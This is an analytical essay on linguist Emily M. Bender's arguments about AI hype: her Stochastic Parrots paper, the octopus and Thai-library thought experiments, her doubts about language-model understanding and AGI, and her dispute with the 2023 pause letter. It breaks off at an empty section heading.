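# Emily M. Bender's Medium Essays on AI Hype and AI Safety

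## Who Emily Bender is and what she means by AI hype

Emily M. Bender is a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington and one of the most prominent academic critics of the artificial intelligence industry. In her Medium essays, she argues that chatbots do not understand language, that "AI" is a sales term, and that warnings of AI catastrophe benefit the companies that build the systems.

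Most of the argument concerns large language models, which are programs that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually train further after that. ChatGPT runs on one. Bender (2024) described language models in more deflating terms in slides on how chatbots work, saying that they capture "the distribution of the spellings" of words and word fragments in a given body of writing. She added that such a model learns only which letters and punctuation are likely to come next. Much of her disagreement with her critics is about whether it learns more than that.

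### From grammars to the effects of language technology

Bender trained as a syntactician. According to her *Curriculum Vitae*, she earned her doctorate at Stanford in 2000 with a dissertation on sentences in African American Vernacular English that leave out the verb "to be". She then worked as a grammar engineer for Japanese at YY Technologies and joined the University of Washington in 2003. Parvi (2022), writing for Bender's department, calls her the founder of its computational linguistics program.

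Grammar engineering means writing a language's rules as software, precisely enough for a computer to work out the structure of a sentence. In 2002 Bender and two colleagues, Dan Flickinger and Stephan Oepen, presented the Grammar Matrix, an open-source starter kit for this work. It supplies core rules meant to hold across languages, and a linguist adds the rules specific to one language. Bender tried it on Wambaya, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia, and later worked on deriving grammars for endangered languages automatically from linguists' annotated examples. In this tradition, someone has to spell out how forms relate to meanings. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that made her a public critic, learned from text alone, so a person with her training would understandably ask where the meaning comes from.

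Since 2016 she has also worked on how language technology affects the people who use it or appear in its data. With Batya Friedman she proposed "data statements", written descriptions of a dataset that let others judge whom it represents. TIME's profile of her reported that she has pushed researchers at least to name the languages they work on, because models often do much worse outside English. UW News' *Q&A* (2022) includes an example of what concerns her. Bender searched the web for a medical phone number for a friend, saw one from her own university among the snippets at the top of the page, and passed it on. After a long hold, the friend reached a nurse who could not help because the friend had a different health plan. Bender said a plain list of links would have made the different plans easy to spot.

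In 2024 Bender was president of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main scholarly society. Her presidential address in Bangkok, *ACL Is Not an AI Conference* (2024), distinguished machine learning, which she called a source of useful techniques, from "AI" as a goal. She argued that researchers who set out to prove that a machine is intelligent fall into bad habits. They train models on datasets so large that nobody can hold back test material the model has not seen, and they compare their results with commercial systems that outsiders cannot inspect. She also said that reviewers dismiss papers that do not use a large language model, but she gave no figures for how often this happens. She listed eight papers from the same conference that had nothing to do with "AI", so the conference was accepting at least some such work.

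### The Stochastic Parrots paper

Outside linguistics, people know Bender mainly for "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?", which she wrote in late 2020 with Timnit Gebru, then co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, and others. The paper's term "stochastic parrot", which people have since argued over, means a language model that strings words together by probability without reference to meaning.

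The paper examines the risks of ever larger models and how developers could reduce them. It reports no experiment. Bender (2026) summarized the answers in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, a lecture for humanities scholars. Large models harm the environment, which affects some people more than others, and their expense limits who can take part in research. Their training data overrepresent dominant viewpoints, and hardly anyone documents what is in them. Even a very large dataset can be narrow because, as Bender pointed out in slides for a medical audience, younger people and people from developed countries contribute disproportionately to the internet. The remaining risks, which do not include human extinction, are that the output can repeat the prejudices in the data and mislead readers.

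Google tried to stop publication. On December 2, 2020, Gebru tweeted that the company had fired her. Google maintained that it had accepted her resignation, and the details remain in dispute. Within a week or so, according to Tech Brew's *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper* (2021), search traffic for "large language models" had gone from zero to 100, presumably on a scale where 100 is the peak. In February 2021 Google also fired Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's co-lead and a co-author of the paper, saying that she had moved confidential files out of the company. The published byline has four names, with Mitchell under the pseudonym "Shmargaret Shmitchell". In her later slides, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (2022), Bender named seven contributors.

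The affair did more to make the paper famous than any single finding in it. It also gave the authors a concrete reason to doubt that AI companies will tolerate staff criticism of their main product, a distrust that recurs in Bender's later writing.

### The blog, the podcast and the book

Five of the Medium posts matter most for her argument about hype and safety:

- April 2022: "On NYT Magazine on AI: Resist the Urge to be Impressed", a reply to Steven Johnson's magazine article on GPT-3.
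- March 2023: a response to the open letter that asked AI labs to pause the training of more powerful systems. The letter's framing, in her view as Marketplace's *Do we have an AI hype problem* (2023) reported it, "misses the mark".
- May 2023: a thought experiment about learning a language from text alone, set in the National Library of Thailand.
- July 2023: a post against the idea of a "schism" between AI ethics and AI safety, common labels for two overlapping communities, one known for work on present harms and the other for work on catastrophic risk.
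- May 2026: "Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions".

The account of her views given here relies on her other publications and on reporting about the posts, not on the posts themselves.

Bender writes op-eds for publications including The Guardian and Scientific American, and hosts the podcast *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000* with Alex Hanna. Hanna is a sociologist who once worked on Google's Ethical AI team and now directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna trace the podcast to a group chat with Gebru and Mitchell in April 2022, the month of Johnson's article. The four were debating how to answer lengthy hype in scientific papers, podcast interviews and long-form journalism. Mitchell suggested responding in the style of *Mystery Science Theater 3000*, a television show whose characters talk over bad science-fiction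 films. A few months later, Bender came across a Medium post by Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google with an estimated reading time of sixty minutes. She and Hanna planned an hour of live commentary on it, but an hour was too short, so they kept going.

*The AI Con* grew out of those broadcasts. Bender told Hendrix (2025), in *Taking on the AI Con*, that the podcast hosts are "always pushing off of something", whereas a book has to make its case on its own. The blog is closer to the podcast, since several posts respond to something another person had just published. The book is the better guide to definitions and premises.

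### What counts as AI hype

Johnson, a writer of popular books on science and technology, published "A.I. Is Mastering Language. Should We Trust What It Says?" in The New York Times Magazine on April 15, 2022. The article was about GPT-3, which OpenAI had opened to a limited set of users in summer 2020. According to New Savanna's *Have we reached a tipping point* (2022), Johnson began with a game of guessing a missing word, then discussed GPT-3 and AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and described the private Silicon Valley dinner that led to OpenAI. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Mastering Language!*, Picciano (2022) quoted Johnson's phrase for GPT-3's prose, "mind-boggling fluency". Johnson had asked the program for the ingredients of Bolognese sauce, a poem in the style of John Ashbery, and an account of the Big Bang for an eight-year-old, and reported "a genuine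 shiver" at the first results.

Bender posted her reply on Medium two days later. She also keeps Johnson's article on a public list of coverage that she says tends to "get the overall story wrong".

Bender and Hanna define hype as "the aggrandizement of some person, artifact, technology, or technique" that the audience must buy or invest in early or else miss out. AI hype also ties this commercial goal to a popular fantasy of sentient machines. Bender and Hanna allow that some sellers believe their own marketing, and by the same reasoning an admiring reporter can promote a product without meaning to. Johnson was not selling GPT-3, and the headline of his article asks whether to trust it. But the headline also has "A.I." mastering language when the article is about a text predictor, which fits the definition well enough.

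Bender and Hanna object to the term "A.I." itself, calling it "a marketing term" that names no coherent set of technologies. They would rather talk about automation and ask what someone is automating. They list five kinds: making decisions, such as who gets bail or a loan; classifying inputs, such as faces in photographs; recommending things to watch or buy; transcribing and translating; and generating text and images. When all five share a name, success at one makes the others look more credible, as when Johnson pairs GPT-3 with AlphaFold. In her 2026 lecture, Bender objected that text generators become harder to criticize when they share a label with useful protein-folding models. She also avoids the term because, as she said in getAbstract Journal's *If It Sounds Like Sci-Fi, It Probably Is* (2023), talk of autonomous thinking entities makes it easier to lose sight of the people who should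 answer for a system and the people whose labor and data went into it.

Bender also counts frightening claims about AI as hype, which puts her at odds with much of the AI safety field. *The AI Con* opens with a United States Senate forum in late 2023, where Senator Chuck Schumer asked researchers and executives for their "p(doom)", the probability they put on catastrophe. The answers ran from 0 to 90 percent. The question was about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. People who worry about this usually have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), a proposed system that could do most intellectual tasks about as well as people can, though definitions vary. Some of them also accept longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Bender and Hanna dismiss the estimates as fantasy with no data behind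 them, and argue that such talk flatters AI's builders by making them appear to control something that could end the world.

The definition has two parts. The claim must overstate what a system is or can do, and somebody must profit from it. The profit is easy to show. By Bender and Hanna's figures, venture capitalists put $27.1 billion into AI and machine learning companies in the second quarter of 2024, nearly half of everything they invested. But a profitable claim can be true, and only evidence about the systems can settle whether a particular claim goes too far. When Bender and Hanna write that claims of a science-fiction world just around the corner have "little basis in reality", they are judging capabilities as of late 2024, and that judgment can go out of date. They also accept some of the technology, naming spell-checkers and software that helps radiologists decide which parts of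 a scan need the closest look as well-tested tools that deserve their place.

### What she asks of journalists

On May 11, 2022, less than four weeks after the Medium reply, Bender published her complaint about AI coverage for general readers in The Seattle Times, under the headline "Look behind the curtain: Don't be dazzled by claims of 'artificial intelligence'". In the 2026 lecture, she turns that advice into questions for readers of technology news to ask. What is the task, and what are the input and output? Does the input contain enough information to produce an accurate output? Where did the training data come from, and how did the developers validate the system? How did they treat the data workers? Who gains if everyone assumes the output is accurate, and could the system be used for surveillance or harassment?

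The questions are useful when applied to Johnson's Bolognese prompt. The input is a request in words, and the output is text that is likely to follow such a request. A correct list of ingredients is good evidence that the training data held many recipes. It is weaker evidence that the program will be right about something people seldom write down, and a shiver down the spine doesn't validate the program. A system that did well on a clearly defined task, with test material its developers had kept out of training, would satisfy most of the questions. The question about who gains is different because it can help a reporter see where to be suspicious, but not whether the claim is false.

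In *Media*, Bender keeps notes beside the links to her press coverage, and they suggest a stricter standard than the questions do. Some record plain errors, such as the BBC misquoting her in 2024 and taking about a month to correct the article. Others concern framing. She accepts that The Atlantic quoted her correctly when she called a new OpenAI system a "magic trick", but objects that the context made it sound as if she had called it magic. She also writes that she tried and failed to talk the reporter of an August 2025 article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, out of the "preconception that LLMs are ever a decent source of information". Correcting a quotation is ordinary journalism, but in this last complaint she expects a reporter to accept, before writing, a contested thesis about what language models can do.

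## Can a language model understand language?

Bender's view that a language model learns only which spellings are likely to come next goes back to *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), a paper on natural language understanding (NLU) that she wrote with Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University in Germany. Bender and Koller argued that a system that learns only from the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. They define form as anything observable, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth and hands. The dispute had begun in 2018 with a blog post, a reply and a very long Twitter thread, according to *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the debate. The paper won a prize at the Association for Computational Linguistics' 2020 conference, and people remember it for its thought experiment about an octopus.

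### The octopus test

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands. They find telegraphs connected by an underwater cable and start sending each other messages. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and over time it learns to predict how B will answer A. It also notices that certain words appear in similar contexts and can often replace one another. Then O cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

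O does well when A only wants to chat about the day, because small talk mostly provides company and a reply only has to be coherent. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it, and asks what B thinks. O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but the message resembles earlier ones about mangos and nails. B often answered those with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends the same reply. A may be satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into it. Finally, a bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. To answer, O would have to connect words to real objects and reason about them, and Bender and Koller conclude that it would fail.

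They tried the bear prompt on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. One completion was advice to punch the bear and run to the store. They also asked GPT-2 to continue the phrase "Three plus five equals", and none of its five attempts gave eight. They wrote that this problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any program trained only to predict text.

That prediction failed before the conference opened. In May 2020, Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI published *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which described GPT-3, a model trained only to predict text. With some worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition in the test right and about 80 percent of the three-digit ones. The researchers searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found 17, so GPT-3 was not recalling most of the answers from its training data.

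Bender and Koller considered whether enough text would let O keep up its impersonation. They answered that people always have new things to say, so O would need to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. GPT-3's arithmetic suggests that a program may instead learn a procedure that also works on cases it has never seen. Current chatbots also give usable advice about bears. The octopus test has not held up as a forecast of what text-trained programs would be able to do. These results don't refute a different claim, that O would not know what it was talking about, however good its advice was.

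### The National Library of Thailand

Bender's later thought experiment is about that remaining claim. In the version in *ChatGPT in a Medical Setting* (Bender, 2023), her slides for a Toronto children's hospital, you are in the National Library of Thailand with unlimited time and Thai food, but nobody to talk to. Someone has removed every document that contains pictures or any writing other than Thai. Bender asks whether you could learn Thai, and how.

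You might look for an illustrated encyclopedia, but those are gone. You might find the most common sequences and deduce that they are grammatical words or endings, or spot a book that is obviously a translation of one you know well. Bender concludes that only the strategies that bring in outside information work.

Most readers will agree that they would be stuck. But they would be trying to connect Thai to things they already know, and they could read only a tiny part of what a computer can process, so their failure is weak evidence about what a program could learn from the same books. The translated book also fits poorly with Bender's conclusion, because readers could recognize it only if the Thai text already contained a pattern that matched a story they knew.

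Bender and Koller had already faced a version of this problem. In 2018 researchers built translation programs from separate collections of text in two languages, without any sentences paired with their translations. Bender and Koller wrote that if such programs ever performed as well as ordinary translation software, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, or it might mean that accurate translation does not require understanding. Anyone who accepts the second explanation can keep the conclusion whatever a program does, and the disagreement is then about what "understanding" means.

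### The premises

The argument behind both stories has four premises:

1. Meaning links language to something outside language.
2. A language model receives only form.
3. Nothing can work out the link from form alone.
4. When the output seems to make sense, readers have supplied the sense.

Bender and Koller state the first one formally. Let E be the set of expressions in a language and I the set of communicative intents, the things a speaker may want to get across. Meaning is then a relation M ⊆ E × I, containing the pairs (e, i) where someone can use expression e to evoke intent i. Understanding means getting from e to i. Conventional meaning, the part that stays constant across uses, is an intermediate step. They write the relation between expressions and their conventional meanings, S, as C ⊆ E × S. If a photographer asks you to "do a Napoleon", you can identify the emperor from the conventional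 meaning of the words, but you need knowledge of the situation to work out that you should put a hand inside your coat flap.

This definition also covers intents about abstract worlds, and their examples include bank accounts and computer file systems. Still, some philosophers hold that part of a word's meaning is its role among other words. Someone who knows that a bachelor is unmarried and that north is opposite south knows something about what those words mean without looking at anything.

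Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google made a similar argument, using the writings of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, and Daniel Kish, who is blind. He suggested that if people can form concepts without a particular sense, language models might too. In her 2024 paper on dehumanization, Bender objected that this compares disabled people to something "patently not human". Her objection is moral and does not show that the inference fails. A better reply is that Keller had touch, and a teacher who spelled words into her hand, so her case is weak evidence about a system with no senses.

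The premise about readers has good support. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a chatbot that followed simple rules. Given "You hate me", it could answer "What makes you think I hate you?" His secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. In her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) explains this effect by saying that people reflexively imagine a mind behind any text to make sense of it, even when no mind is there. But even if readers supply some of the sense, they may not supply all of it. A generous reader can find wisdom in a vague reply, but whether a sum is correct doesn't depend on who reads it.

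### What a program can learn from text alone

The argument then depends on whether form carries enough information to work out some of the link. Bender and Koller appeal to studies of children, who do not pick up a language from television. In one experiment, babies from English-speaking homes learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from short sessions with a live speaker, but not from recordings. This is weaker evidence about machines than the failures of BERT, a Google language model, which Bender and Koller also cite. BERT did surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments until two researchers, Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao, added negated versions of the questions. Its score then fell to chance, because it had been relying on words that hinted at the right answer.

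Later experiments looked inside the models. For their 2022 paper *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on 20 million random games of Othello. The model received each game only as a list of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board, yet its top choice for the next move was illegal only about 0.01 percent of the time. To rule out memorization, the researchers trained another copy without any game that began with one particular opening, which excluded nearly a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on the excluded games was 0.02 percent.

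They then trained a second, smaller program, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the model's internal activity. The probe was wrong about 1.7 percent of the time, compared with 26.2 percent for a probe of an untrained model. They also edited the internal activity to match a board on which one piece had changed color. Judged against that new board, the model got an average of 2.68 moves wrong before the edit and 0.12 after it. So the model had built something that works like a board and was using it to choose moves.

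Othello is a small world, and the list of moves determines the board exactly, whereas English text does not determine the state of the real world. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark tested something closer to ordinary language in their 2023 paper *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They fitted a linear formula to predict the latitude and longitude of tens of thousands of named places from the internal activity of Llama 2, a text-only model from Meta. On places left out of the fitting, the formula for the largest model accounted for about 91 percent of the variation. This is weaker evidence than the Othello result, because such a formula can find information that the model never uses. The formula also recovers only approximate locations, which are only part of what a person learns by visiting a place.

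Bender and Koller write that BERT had "probably learned something about meaning", which they call an incomplete reflection of actual meaning, but they claim that text is "not sufficient signal" to learn even conventional meaning. However, the Othello model learned what its symbols stand for, in the sense of where each move puts a piece and which pieces it turns over. Text evidently carries a good deal of structure from the world its authors were writing about, but it also leaves a lot out, and nobody has measured how much.

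### Training that goes beyond text

Bender and Koller limit their 2020 argument to programs trained to predict strings of text. If developers add data that ties words to the world, they write, a model could conceivably learn meaning to the extent that the data represent what speakers intend. They mention text with photographs, and dialogues with a record of whether each exchange succeeded. In one thought experiment, they had argued that a model that reads all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, could never learn to run a program. Colleagues pointed out that the code includes tests that pair inputs with correct outputs. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner could get partial grounding from these tests, provided its developers had equipped it to recognize and interpret them.

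Developers now train the leading chatbots on images matched with text, and have people rate the answers, which gives the model information about whether a reply did what the person wanted. They also reward the model when its code passes tests or a proof checker accepts its proof, much like the Java learner that Bender and Koller allowed for. So the premise that a model receives only form, which was true of GPT-3 in 2020, is false of these systems.

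Bender has not changed the premise to match. In 2024 she still wrote that language models are "trained only on form", and in the encyclopedia article she writes that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are "only manipulating linguistic form" at a fundamental level. The same article describes how ratings by data workers and users help set a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. She cites this as an example of hidden and badly paid labor, which it often is. But if those ratings shape the weights, then the model is also trained on some information about what people mean.

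She could answer that ratings and captions are still only data. The research on children she cites emphasizes joint attention, in which a child and an adult attend to the same thing and both know it, and a rating on a screen is a poor substitute for that. The objection is reasonable, but it only supports the claim that models have limited grounding, which is much weaker than the claim that they have none.

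### The mathematical results of 2026

Bender went further than the octopus paper when she spoke at Harvey Mudd College in November 2024. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’* quoted her as saying that when a language model's output is correct, it is correct "just by chance". She compared asking a language model a question to asking a Magic 8 Ball, the toy that gives a random answer when you shake it.

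Mathematics is a good place to check this. In 1946 Paul Erdős conjectured that, for points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026 and that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that another old conjecture, the Jacobian conjecture, is false in three or more dimensions. It concerns when one set of polynomial formulas can undo another. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

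These results refute the idea that models only repeat their training text, which could not have contained a disproof that nobody had found. Open problems also avoid Bender's complaint that training sets are now too large for anyone to hold back fresh test questions, because an unsolved problem has no answer to leak. The models presumably drew on published ideas, as mathematicians do. Bender's phrase "just by chance" is wrong if it means that the correct answers are luck. She may mean that training rewards only likely wording, not truth. That was roughly fair to GPT-3, but training that rewards checked proofs does select for correct ones.

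Whether the results show understanding depends on which part of her definition one applies. Bender and Koller require conventional meanings to come with a way of testing whether sentences are true in a model of the world, and mathematics has this built in. A program that can refute a conjecture about points and distances has connected the statement to those objects about as well as anyone could ask. The program also has to work out what its user wants proved, which is a modest case of getting from an expression (e) to the communicative intent behind it (i). If understanding requires having intentions of one's own, or sharing a world with other people, a proof is not evidence either way.

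### Her replies, and the quarrel over the parrot

Bender debated the question in March 2025 with Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who had earlier led a Microsoft paper that claimed to find "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. The Computer History Museum, which hosted the debate, describes it in *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025). Bender said the claim that language models understand is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence, including training data that others can inspect. She argued that people who put text in and get plausible text out may think they are seeing reasoning, but are only testing how closely the system models its training data. Bubeck agreed that benchmarks do not show understanding, which he described as a continuum. He thought people could judge it only by probing a system to see how deep it can go.

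Bender's demand for open training data makes sense when the answers to a test might already be online. It matters much less for a new proof, which a mathematician can check without knowing how the model was trained. Bubeck had said that people would not accept mathematical breakthroughs from language models until they fully understood the results. This may have been too cautious, since a counterexample that takes minutes to verify can be accepted before it is fully understood.

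In June 2026, soon after the Erdős disproof, Bender gave IEEE Spectrum an interview that was mainly about the phrase "stochastic parrot". According to the summary in AInauten's *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on “Stochastic Parrots”*, she said that she and her co-authors meant it only for large language models that generate text, not for all AI, and that it was not an insult. In WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, she called it a way to "make vivid" the idea that the systems do not understand.

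People disagree about the phrase "stochastic parrot" partly because they use it to make different claims. Some take it to mean that models copy text. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) did not say this, and stitching pieces of text together can produce something new. Others use the phrase to dismiss the whole field. The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026), who published a close reading of the original passage in October, calls the analogy "increasingly contested" and notes that both Bender and Margaret Mitchell wrote updates on it this year. "Haphazardly" is now the least accurate word in the original definition, because a model is not working haphazardly when it finds a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.

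In 2022 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". Bender reads this as an attempt to defend his product by playing down the difference between it and people. She now refuses to talk with anyone who will not accept her humanity as a starting point. She is entitled to that, and it is rude to demand that she prove she isn't a parrot. But if prediction rules out understanding, it is fair to ask how much of what human brains do is also prediction, and one can ask this without doubting that anybody is human.

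### The case against artificial general intelligence

Bender's objection to AGI starts with the name. In her encyclopedia article, she traces "artificial intelligence" to a grant proposal that John McCarthy and three colleagues wrote in 1955 for a summer project at Dartmouth College. She writes that they needed one name to cover a set of unrelated problems and wanted to keep their distance from Norbert Wiener's rival field of cybernetics. They also conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence, and by calling this a conjecture they avoided having to support it. Bender adds that the idea of measuring intelligence with a single number comes from race science. At the 2025 debate, she objected to the assumption that AGI must arrive eventually.

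Bender is right that anyone who announces AGI should say which tasks they mean. But someone who doesn't believe in IQ can still ask whether a single program does most intellectual work as well as people, and we can't answer that question by tracing the history of a term. Bender also distrusts tests for AGI. When the moderator raised ARC, a set of puzzles meant to measure progress toward AGI, she replied that any benchmark is a selection with a "whole wide world" outside it. That is true, but it also applies to the licensing exams she prefers for people.

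Her more testable claim is that the generality is an illusion. Programs that predict how proteins fold, play chess, translate and chat "are all separate systems", she writes, and "they are all purpose-built". She distinguishes three meanings researchers give to generality: a system works on data it was not developed with, one method works on many kinds of training data, or an algorithm learns as flexibly as a person. She accepts the first two as ordinary machine learning and regards the third as the source of the trouble.

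AlphaFold and the famous chess and Go programs were indeed separate systems. But chatbots already fit the description badly in January 2026, the date on her article, since a single one could translate, write code and hold a conversation, and they fit it worse now. Fable, which helped refute the Jacobian conjecture, is a general-purpose model that also writes software. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that the general-purpose GPT-6 models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, which specialized biology programs usually do. In laboratory tests, proteins based on the designs showed signs of binding to all five targets. About 11 percent of the designs bound, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, November 2026).

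When one model writes the code, works on the proof and directs the specialized tools, that model has all of these abilities, however it is marketed. Bender could reply that purpose-built parts are still in use, since specialized models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates. She could also say that companies deliberately train their models on code and mathematics, which makes such a model a program with many purposes built in. Both points are correct, but neither shows that these abilities belong to separate systems.

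She has continued her criticism. In September 2026, after Altman declared that "the Singularity", or runaway technological progress, had arrived, she and Hanna criticized his claim and similar essays by Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg on Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026). She still has a case if generality is taken in its strongest sense, as the ability to pick up new skills the way people do. A person can learn a new card game from a few minutes of play, while these models become versatile only after training on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. A long list of skills does not show that a model learns new ones as a person does.

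## The 2023 pause letter and the charge of longtermism

Bender's doubts about language models became part of a policy dispute in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. The signatories called on all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 1,800 people had signed by March 31, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. They included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

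The signatories argued that labs were in an "out-of-control race" to build "ever more powerful digital minds" that even their makers could not understand or reliably control. They asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda, take over every job, or eventually replace us. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outsiders to audit. If the labs refused to stop, the signatories wanted governments to make them. They also called for new regulators, liability for harm caused by AI, public money for safety research, and watermarks or other ways to trace synthetic media.

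The letter opens with the claim that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research". Its first footnote, attached to that sentence, cites the Stochastic Parrots paper.

### The reply from the paper's authors

Bender responded in a Twitter thread, calling some of the letter's claims "unhinged", Reuters reported. Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* quoted her as agreeing that the labs were racing out of control. But she wrote that none of them had built a "digital mind" or was about to. She was worried about the concentration of power, systems of oppression, and damage to the information and natural ecosystems. She then published the main points of the thread on Medium as "Policy makers: Please don't fall for the distractions of #AIhype".

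On March 31 the paper's four listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, issued a joint statement. Fox Business quoted it at length in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. The four agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including provenance and watermarking systems, which they said they had proposed in 2021, but they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations. They rejected talk of "powerful digital minds" as imaginary, and wrote that it was "indeed time to act" against the exploitative practices of the companies claiming to build them.

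The summary in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* urges regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labor practices. It attributes AI's harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems", not to the systems themselves.

The two sets of proposals overlap more than the tone suggests. Both sides wanted synthetic media labeled and companies held accountable for their actions. But the press mostly covered the quarrel. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, for example, described the letter in its headline as "getting blasted by the very researchers it cites". PC Gamer also mentioned a report that several signatures were fake, including Chinese president Xi Jinping's. FLI then began verifying new signatories.

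### Reactions from other researchers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who write about exaggerated claims for AI, published a partly similar critique and recommended Bender's thread to their readers. In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, they agreed with the signatories that misinformation, jobs and safety are three of the main risks, but thought the letter had chosen a speculative version of each. Propagandists, for example, find it harder to distribute false stories than to write them. Narayanan and Kapoor were more worried about people relying on inaccurate output. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41 of them.

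They also doubted that a pause could work. Language models cost far less to build than nuclear weapons, many people already knew how to make them, and a version of Meta's LLaMA ran on a 2020 MacBook. They preferred to apply product safety and consumer protection rules to each use, such as search or medicine. They accepted that the long-term impact of AI deserves thought, which makes their position milder than Bender's.

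Her Medium post also started a short argument on mailing lists of the World Wide Web Consortium, the web standards body. Rehm (2023), a researcher at a German AI institute, called the letter "nothing but hype" and invited everyone to read the post. Krzysztof Janowicz, a professor of geoinformatics, objected that such posts were no longer about science "but about activism", in a message that Carvalho (2023) quoted. Janowicz also called the parrot analogy deeply misleading. But he feared that most online content could be synthetic by 2024, which is close to Bender's concern about the information ecosystem.

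Young (2023) wrote that if he came across an unexploded mine, he would not wait for "peer-reviewed" confirmation before telling his family not to step on it. That is sensible once someone has found a mine, but Bender denied that the danger existed, and in March 2023 the signatories had little direct evidence to offer her.

### The use of the Stochastic Parrots paper

Max Tegmark, FLI's president, told Reuters that citing someone "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence". By that test the citation was a mistake, because the sentence is about systems with human-competitive intelligence, and the paper's authors thought no such systems existed. The paper does warn of "extreme harms", but from applications that convincingly imitate people, which a program can do without human-level intelligence.

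Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut made a similar complaint about the letter's use of her work. She had argued that AI already in use could affect decisions about war and climate change, and told Reuters that it "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to make those dangers worse. The letter also cited Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who stood by it. He thought it sensible to consider "black swan events", which look unlikely but would be devastating.

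So Bender and her co-authors were right to object. But the letter cited 12 works, and its argument for a pause would be about as strong without theirs.

### What longtermism explains

The four authors wrote that they were not surprised to see such a letter from "a longtermist organization". They associated FLI with a future in which enhanced posthumans colonize space and create trillions of digital people. Other critics told Popular Science that longtermism has roots in eugenics. The philosopher Émile Torres told the magazine that the letter came about after longtermists promoted AGI as humanity's savior, billionaires paid companies to develop it, and everyone involved became frightened by the speed of progress.

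Longtermism can change a person's priorities a great deal. Suppose a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. Someone who counts them all equally will value lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million as highly as saving a million lives, since 10¹² × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁶. Few present-day problems are as important by that measure, even if the estimate of the risk is little better than a guess. Policymakers who don't share this view therefore have good reason to ask whether they should adopt FLI's priorities.

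But whether an AI system will escape its developers' control depends on how the system works and what the developers do, not on an organization's philosophy. Longtermists may act on weaker evidence than other people would, which is a reason to check their evidence carefully rather than dismiss it without checking.

The letter's defenders can also reply that their case does not depend on future people. Human extinction would kill the about eight billion people alive now, so even a 1 percent chance of it amounts to 80 million expected deaths. The letter does not mention space or digital people, and two of its four questions are about propaganda and jobs. In an FAQ quoted by Fox Business, FLI said that AI "of any capacity" creates harms, including discrimination, misinformation and environmental damage. But Torres fairly noted that the letter did not acknowledge harm that companies like OpenAI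 had already done. Kenyan contractors, for instance, had reportedly earned poverty-level wages for reviewing graphic material to improve ChatGPT.

### Warnings as advertising

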